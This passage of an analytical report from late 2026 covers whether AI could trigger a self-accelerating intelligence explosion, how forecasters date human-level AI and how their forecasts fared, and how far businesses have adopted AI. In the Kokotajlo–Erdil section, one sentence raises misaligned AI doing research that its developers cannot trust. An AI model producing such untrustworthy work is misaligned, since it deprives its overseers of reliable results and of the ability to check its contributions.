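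The value of r could not stay above 1 forever, because there must be some limit to how much a fixed set of chips can do. Progress would slow as software approached that limit. If the limit is far away, an explosion could still be large enough to reach human-level AI.

### Scarce experiments

The feedback model assumes that research depends only on labour. In practice, AI researchers may have to wait for chips to test their ideas, and adding researchers doesn't add chips. If labour has a weight of 0.55 and the compute for experiments stays fixed, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only 2^0.55, or about 46%. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. With r = 1.5, the first three doublings take 12, 13 and 14 months, so there is no explosion. With this weight, progress accelerates only if r is above about 1.8.

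People who expect an intelligence explosion can reasonably reply that better software also reduces the compute experiments need. If an algorithm trains an equally capable model with half the compute, a company can run twice as many such experiments on the same chips. That would restore much of the feedback, though some experiments have to be as large as the next model, and the compute they need does not fall while models keep growing. AI could also choose experiments more carefully and stop failing ones early.

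Companies' compute is also growing, by about threefold a year on Kwa's estimate. Under the same weights, that raises research effort by a factor of 1.6 annually with no help from AI. It is unclear how long chip factories and power supplies can sustain that growth. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Brinsa, an Anthropic researcher told METR that staff had left some ideas untested because coding each one could take up to two days, so labour was at least part of the old limit. But Anthropic redacted the details on bottlenecks, and one year of faster progress is weak evidence about the effects of a workforce a thousand times larger.

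### Benchmarks and real ability

Anthropic's index may also rise faster than its models' real usefulness. It measures tasks that a program or another model can grade, and AI improves fastest on those tasks. Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearing saturation. METR is unsure how far the gains extend to broader work.

Treating points on the index as units of ability could lead to large errors. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier attempt to interpret the index, converted the rise in score between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview into METR's time horizons, and predicted that Mythos Preview would reach 87 hours at 50% success. METR later estimated about 17 hours, a fifth of the prediction, though the true figure could be higher because METR's tasks were unreliable above 16 hours.

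But AI research also has many clear measures of progress, as Patel argues, and models have become very good at improving some of them. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code run three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, but the comparison with people on the same task is fair.

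The benchmark objection is stronger against claims about human-level AI than against claims of faster research, because a self-improving system could become excellent at everything that can be scored while remaining mediocre at the rest. Patel answers that methods discovered this way have usually turned out to be general.

### Research judgment

Research also involves deciding what to test. Models did little better than chance at choosing between AI safety proposals, and Anthropic acknowledges that people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

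Anthropic has some evidence that its models are getting better at choosing the next step in research. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged Opus 4.5's answer better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time, so a model that took over every decision could easily make the research worse.

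In another test, Claude agents worked on how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

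Anthropic argues that judgment matters less than critics suppose, because most progress comes from trying many small improvements and great insights are rare. The company also says that AI speeds up research even if people keep making the decisions. A rule from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how far this can go. If people must do a fraction f of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest k times faster, the whole project speeds up by

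1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

If humans must still do 5% of the work, even infinitely fast AI can make the project at most 20 times faster. AI that is ten times faster than humans would make it about seven times faster. The need for human judgment could therefore prevent a runaway explosion but still allow a very large acceleration. Anthropic has already seen this effect in its own work, where human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. Claude now reviews every change as well, which moves some of the remaining human work to AI but makes the quality of AI's judgment more important.

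### Kokotajlo and Erdil on a software-only explosion

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accept much of the same evidence but disagree about what it implies. They discuss a "software-only singularity", in which AI uses a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data ever more efficiently. Efficiency would improve by many factors of ten, and ten years of progress might take six months.

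Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. He thinks companies are close to fully automating AI research and are slightly more likely than not to do so in 2027. Progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He expects today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something, to disappear quickly because automated researchers would work on them at great speed.

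Erdil puts the chance of the explosion at 10% to 20% over the next three years, and thinks the evidence cannot support a high probability. This estimate is compatible with AI speeding up research today, because the explosion requires the loop to continue well beyond the first gains without a large increase in chips or real-world data. Nobody has yet observed that stage.

Erdil's caution about the later stages seems right on the evidence so far. But a 10% to 20% chance is still high for an event this large, and both men think governments need a plan for it. They also discussed whether misaligned AI would slow the loop by doing research that its developers could not trust.

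Data from 2027 could narrow the disagreement. If Claude comes to lead most of Anthropic's research and progress stays at about twice the old pace, returns are probably diminishing too fast for an intelligence explosion. If progress reaches four times the old pace without a matching increase in compute, Kokotajlo's view will be much harder to dismiss. Outsiders could tell which had happened only if the companies published the measurements that Anthropic has so far kept private.

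## When do forecasters expect human-level AI, and how accurate have they been?

Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of human-level AI range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Several people who build AI or forecast it for a living expect it within about three years, whereas the median forecast among experts on the LEAP panel is 2050. Since 2024, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, especially in mathematics, but they were right that AI would not yet change national output or employment much.

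### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project gives some of the earliest dates. In the project's November update, Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that Legg has provisionally raised his estimate from 50% to 65% for AI that matches most people at typical cognitive tasks. Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo gave their dates in Patel's interview of November 27.

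| Forecaster | When | What would arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years, no probability given |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
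| Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | 50% by 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | 50% by 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
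| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

The LEAP experts' median date of 2050 applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The same calculation for the experts' other dates gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. Combining medians from two questions is only approximate, but a 20% chance by 2039 shows that the experts don't dismiss the possibility that AGI is near.

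Experts also disagree a lot, which a median doesn't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Experts were giving dates near 2050 long before ChatGPT. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent expected even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts' larger surveys of researchers gave 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, summed up the answers as "sooner than we thought". Other methods now give earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026)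 puts the central estimates of prediction markets and of models that extrapolate from computing power in the 2030s.

### How the wording of a question moves the date

The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI would reach human level at every task by 2047 and in every occupation by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly identical. People can therefore cite the same survey for or against the claim that researchers expect human-level AI within a generation, depending on which date they quote.

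Grace and colleagues put the task question to 1,714 people and the occupation question to 774 others. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents gave a 10% chance of reaching the task milestone by 2027 and the occupation milestone by 2037, so the gap at that probability is ten years instead of 69.

The same question can produce very different dates depending on how it is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the chance after fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the task milestone, the first group's answers implied even odds after 17 years and the second group's after 34. Mentioning a period of 50 years may make a distant date seem more reasonable. The published date of 2047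 combines the answers of the two groups, which separately give 2040 and 2057.

The median forecast can also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that they must fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves. Grace and colleagues averaged them. If one person were certain that human-level AI would arrive in 2030 and another were certain of 2100, the average curve would stay at 50% between those years, and a slightly different method could put the median almost anywhere in that period.

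The wording of a LEAP question also caused problems. In the first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first presented as a probability. But someone sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as someone who saw a 23% chance that everybody would. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected both its paper and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

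### Trends and self-improvement

Differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project compares AI with top experts, a higher standard than LEAP's 90th-percentile professionals, yet its predicted date is decades earlier. LEAP also sets a price limit and requires a commercial product, but those conditions seem unlikely to take more than twenty years to meet.

Forecasters differ more over whether recent trends will continue. When LEAP's spring survey opened, the longest software tasks that AI could do with 80% success took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert gave even odds that this length would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Getting from 1.5 to 8 hours takes 2.4 doublings. AI would get there in March 2027 at METR's post-2023 rate of one doubling every 131 days, or in September 2027 at the older rate of one every seven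 months. The experts' answer fits a doubling time of a year and a half or more, so they either expected progress to slow sharply or gave the trend little weight.

Beliefs about self-improvement have an even greater effect on the median. Suppose that without an intelligence explosion, there is a 50% chance of full automation by 2045. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance of an explosion before 2030 would have a median of perhaps around 2040, when the chance of full automation without an explosion reaches 37.5% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5). A forecaster who sees a chance of just over 50% would have a median before 2030. A difference of about 30 percentage points on one question therefore moves the median by more than ten years. Erdil and Kokotajlo differ in roughly this way, and Patel reports that both think their probabilities are not hugely different.

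Forecasters disagreed about AI self-improvement before the recent evidence from Anthropic. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would make six years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in two years. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This would be a threefold speed-up, the top of the range that METR considered plausible for Anthropic this autumn.

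People inside AI companies expect faster progress than outsiders do. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic's responding staff and 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Both groups could be right about their own jobs, since many Anthropic employees write software and most Americans do not. Staff can also see unreleased models, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously, but they profit if AI succeeds, which could bias them.

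### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company and then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027. The authors considered this the most likely path, but their median forecasts were later. By early 2026, Kokotajlo expected AI to fully automate coding in 2029, and Eli Lifland expected it in the early 2030s. Both have since moved their dates earlier twice.

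These dates refer to the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

| Median date for the Automated Coder | Start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the April change partly to METR's new tasks and models, which led them to shorten their estimates of the doubling time of AI's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he assumed an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Nobody knows the right figure, so this part of the revision was a judgment.

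For the August revision, the group added a simpler method that does not use time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start with the coding uplift u, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assume that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals of D months. If the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait is

D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

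Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. With these estimates, the Automated Coder would arrive in 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21, months from August 2026, in May 2028. This date is fairly robust to errors in the current uplift. If AI sped up programmers by only 1.2 times, the top of the range METR had measured in a study that METR thought underestimated the effect, the date would be a year later. Errors in the doubling time have a larger effect. Doubling it to 10 months would move the date to early 2030.

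Kokotajlo and Lifland were less certain than their median dates imply. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070. Their medians were only about two years apart, but Lifland gave much more weight to the possibility that progress would stall for decades.

METR's report on Anthropic prompted the largest revision. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought that the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They supported the new date with several calculations. Extending the recent improvement in models' research judgment in a straight line gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's automation levels gave late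 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of their speed-up gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because most of the calculations depend on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of that data. If those overstate the speed-up, nearly all the dates are too early. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

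### How forecasts have held up since 2024

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the concrete predictions in their own scenario, *AI 2027*. They found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised this to about 75%, and by August their estimate was 70% to 90%. *AI 2027* places superintelligence 32 months after its publication. Reaching it would take about 49 months at 65% of the scenario's pace, which moves the date to mid-2029, or about 36 months at 90%, which moves it to spring 2028.

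The 65% figure depends on how the authors group their predictions. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. Progress was slower than predicted on some measures and faster on others. *AI 2027* predicted that the best models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of that year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The speed-up of AI research was behind the scenario in February, but if METR is right about Anthropic, it was five months ahead by November.

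Most forecasters were less accurate and underestimated the pace of progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of results with predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public. The conclusion suits Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but Todd's own forecasts also underestimated the pace.

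| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
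| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (AI researchers, December 2024) | Around 2054 | By November 2026 |

Forecasters made their largest error in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a million-dollar award, was proved with AI in November 2026. That was about 28 years before the median date that researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 had given for problems of this kind. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who got it right. Gary Marcus had called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

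Todd gives two reasons for forecasting slower progress than occurred. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a figure about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd had also misread benchmark scores. When a model improves steadily, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can rise much faster than expected.

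If one mistake about the trend made a dozen forecasts too slow, the dozen errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve. They are still evidence against the slowest forecasts for tests and software, but they are weaker evidence about LEAP's date for AGI, because that date depends on every non-physical occupation, including ones in which no benchmark measures success.

Forecasters were much more accurate about the economy than about mathematics. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there have been none. They could be right about the economy and wrong about mathematics because AI systems gain abilities before they are widely used.

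Company leaders were usually too optimistic, but by less than their critics thought. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to eighteen months. Some bolder predictions failed completely, such as the one in 1965 by the economist Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, that machines would be able to do any work a person can within twenty years. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* reported on an analysis of about 8,600 predictions made between 2009 and 2023. With less than a month of 2026 left, no model meets the usual definitions of AGI. Geoffrey Hinton was wrong in a different way when he advised in 2016 that we stop training radiologists, because he treated skill at reading scans as the whole job.

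Some open forecasts will be easy to check. By the end of 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament gave AGI about a 1% chance of arriving by 2030. That estimate will prove a serious mistake if Legg's or Hassabis's forecast is even roughly right.

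### Forecasts that multiply obstacles

Another way to forecast is to list every step that must happen and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in a contest on the future of AI. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that companies have already deployed at scale. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI.

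| Step, given that the earlier ones succeed | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
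| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The cost of running AGI lowers the probability most in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast. They estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and think it 80% likely that AGI will need within a factor of 10,000 of that. They also estimate that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expect hardware to improve at most a hundredfold in fifteen years, so better algorithms would have to make up the rest.

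Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance of both A and B is the chance of A times the chance of B given A, and the same rule extends to ten steps. But people tend to judge each obstacle separately, even though whatever overcomes one often helps with the next.

Suppose there are five technical steps and two equally likely futures. In one, AI research goes well and each step has a 90% chance. In the other, it goes badly and each has a 30% chance. Judged separately, every step has a 60% chance, and multiplying five of them gives about 8%. The correct answer is

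½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.3⁵ ≈ 30%

This is nearly four times as high. Each success makes it more likely that the world is in the good future, so the correct probabilities to multiply are about 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%. Using 60% all five times ignores the evidence from earlier successes.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. In the online discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they agree that AI progress, running costs and the need for factories are "massively correlated", and say that their 46% for chips and power would have been much lower if they had not assumed that the earlier steps succeeded. They also argue that success can make later steps harder. A country that feared losing its export markets and military power to a rival's AGI might be more likely to start a war, and governments would be more likely to regulate a technology that threatened most jobs.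 In the toy example, success only makes later steps more likely, so the correction is too large if they are right about war and regulation.

A separate problem is that a step belongs in the product only if the goal is impossible without it, and some steps may have alternatives. One step, which the paper gives a 40% chance, is finding a way for AI to learn faster than humans, since many skills take people years to acquire. But a company can copy a trained model onto thousands of machines, so AI might need to go through slow training for a job only once. If that route had a 50% chance of working whenever fast learning failed, the chance of passing the step would rise from 40% to 70% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5). The authors reply that their steps are general enough to cover different kinds of AI, and that they make only one strong assumption about technology, which is that AGI will run on ordinary transistors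 made in expensive factories.

Together, a few such changes raise the total from 0.4% to about 21%. Raising the learning step to 70% brings it to 0.7%. If AI turned out to need far less computation than the brain estimate implies, the step for running costs might rise from 16% to 80%, which would bring the total to 3.5%. AI would then also need fewer chips and power stations, and raising that step to 80% brings the total to 6%. Human-level cognitive work does not need robots, and removing that step brings the total to 10%. Finally, a three-year delay from a war or depression matters much less if AI would otherwise have arrived in 2030 rather than 2042. If the chance of avoiding all five risks of derailment were 80%, instead of the paper's 38%, the total would be about 21%.

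These replacement figures are only illustrative, but the one for running costs has some support. A brain performing 10²⁰ operations per second would match tens of thousands of leading AI chips, and language models already equal people at many tasks with a tiny fraction of that computing power. The estimate for robots has held up better. The paper makes a more persuasive case against AI doing most physical work by 2043 than against human-level AI for desk work.

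Even if every step seems reasonable, an estimate of 0.4% makes sense only if the framework is almost certainly right. A reader who saw a 20% chance that the framework is wrong, and in that case accepted 30%, a figure near the middle of the judges' range, would end up at about 6%. Erdil doubts that an intelligence explosion is near but still gives even odds of full automation by 2040, three years before the paper's deadline.

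Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite their forecasting records in support. Sanders won prizes in several tournaments. Allyn-Feuer predicted in 2016 that Level 4 self-driving cars would not be commercialised, or close to it, by 2021, and counts that prediction as a success, although Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

LEAP's panellists disagree about whether investment in AI will continue, which could determine whether AGI arrives by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in the panel's fourth wave, some attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected better agents to let companies increase their revenue dramatically without hiring more people. AI revenue has grown rapidly since then, which supports the second view but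 does not show that the spending will pay for itself. If investors lost confidence, research, chip production and power supply would all slow at once, so a forecaster who treated these as independent obstacles and multiplied their probabilities would count the same event three times.

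## How far has AI been integrated into ordinary work?

By November 2026, a quarter of American businesses used AI in some part of their work, up from about a sixth a year earlier. Most of these businesses use it lightly, and few have reorganised anything around it. Its effect on national employment and productivity is still too small to distinguish from ordinary ups and downs. How long the effect stays that small depends on whether firms are slow to adopt AI because they need time to reorganise or because it cannot yet do enough of the work.

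### Why adoption figures disagree

Recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*), because researchers ask different people and count different things (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of businesses, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the results. Ramp, which supplies companies with payment cards, counts the customers that pay for AI, and Kharazian (2026) gives the latest figures in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives, and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed people at mostly larger organisations around the world.

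| Source | Who is covered | What counts as adoption | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | To November 1, 2026 | 25.0% |
| Ramp | US businesses that use Ramp | A payment for AI during the month | October 2026 | 56.8% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm currently uses AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
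| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

A small change in a survey question's wording can greatly change the measured rate of AI use. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) describes how the Census Bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", so a restaurant that used a chatbot only to write job adverts could fairly answer no. In November 2025, the bureau began asking about "any of its business functions", and the national figure jumped from about 10% to 17%. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the figure under the new question rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Comparing the October figure with the roughly 12% recorded under the old question in September 2025 would wrongly suggest that use had more than tripled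 in about a year.

The bureau changed the question again in October 2026. To comply with an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly known as AI. The national figure went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

Between the two changes, the share of businesses using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points in under eleven months. The share would reach half in late 2029 if it kept adding points at that rate, or in mid-2028 if it kept growing by the same percentage each year.

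Ramp's figure is higher mainly because its customers are unusual. Company size cannot explain the difference, since even the largest firms in the Census survey are well below Ramp's average. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) finds that industry matters much more than size in Ramp's data, with adoption highest in software and publishing. It also notes that Ramp's data miss free tools and AI features built into other software, so the true share among its customers is probably higher.

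The executives' survey is harder to reconcile with the Census figure, which was about 18% over the same months. The Census counts only AI use in the past two weeks, and most of the businesses it covers are very small, but neither difference seems large enough to explain a fourfold gap. Question wording and who agrees to answer probably matter too. The Census figure is the best estimate of how many American businesses use AI, though it counts a five-person shop and a bank with 50,000 staff equally.

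### Light use in most firms, heavy use in a few

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. McKinsey's respondents were more positive, and 37% credited AI with some benefit to earnings, but that is their own impression, and many worked for very large companies.

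Payment data show that firms use AI unevenly. In October 2026, Kharazian found that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee a month on AI, less than the price of one typical subscription. Among the top 1% of spenders, the median was $10,200 per employee a month, or about $122,000 a year, which is more than many full-time salaries. Those firms are mostly technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital, and they account for 80% of what customers of the payments company Ramp spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Spending understates the growth in use because prices are falling. The average price of processing a given amount of text fell by 21% in one month.

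Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. The clearest sign that AI is spreading to other work is in customer service, whose share of this spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because firms were installing chatbots.

Employees still appear to start most of the work that AI does. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about a seventh (14%) of weekly use. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that Sunday's share among Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card purchases. Stevens concludes that employees start and supervise most AI use. The data are stronger evidence that employees start the work than that they supervise it, because an agent that an employee started on a Tuesday and left alone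 for six hours would produce the same pattern. Sunday use still grew in absolute terms if total use rose by more than about 56%.

### Revenue, productivity and jobs

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the number of businesses using AI. You and Bye (2026) estimate in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's run rate alone reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A few heavy users supply most of this revenue, so it can triple even when the typical firm's use of AI barely changes.

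Anthropic is preparing for much wider use. It has agreed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is about $108 billion a year, more than its current revenue. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that its growth could slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026). Ramp's customers increased their spending on Anthropic's models by only 0.5% in October, but Anthropic's total revenue surged that month, so most of the increase probably came from customers outside Ramp's data.

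American productivity has grown well recently, but not unusually fast by historical standards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8, reports that output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the highest since 2020. The first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6%, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). A quarterly figure that can be revised this much is weak evidence. Growth over the whole year was 2.4%.

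Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2% since 1947. The improvement began three years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of it. AI could still have had a modest effect that isn't visible yet. If every worker used AI as much as the surveyed executives and did the tasks they used it for 30% faster, output per hour would rise by about 1.1% in total. Spread over three years, that gain would be easy to miss in national statistics, and the head of a single firm might not notice it either.

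The latest jobs figures are poor evidence of mass replacement by AI. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that unemployment also fell, because the number of people working or looking for work shrank, and that this number had fallen by a million in a year. Some of those people may have left because AI reduced their prospects, but one economist Rainey quotes thinks employers have few idle workers left to hire. Rainey also credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

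Few firms report that AI has changed their total employment or taken over employees' tasks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a Census supplement covering November 2025 to February 2026, in which 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, 2.3% said it had increased employment, and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Only about a tenth of firms using AI said it had taken over a task from an employee. Of those, 29% said it had taken over a moderate or large number of tasks. That share had nearly doubled in two years, but these firms still make up well under 1% of all firms.

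AI may have reduced employment among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others (cited in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether a young person's employer had adopted AI. If AI had caused the decline directly, the decline should have been larger at firms that used AI. Firms may therefore have hired less partly for other reasons, although they could also have stopped hiring because they expected to use AI later.

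### What firms have to change

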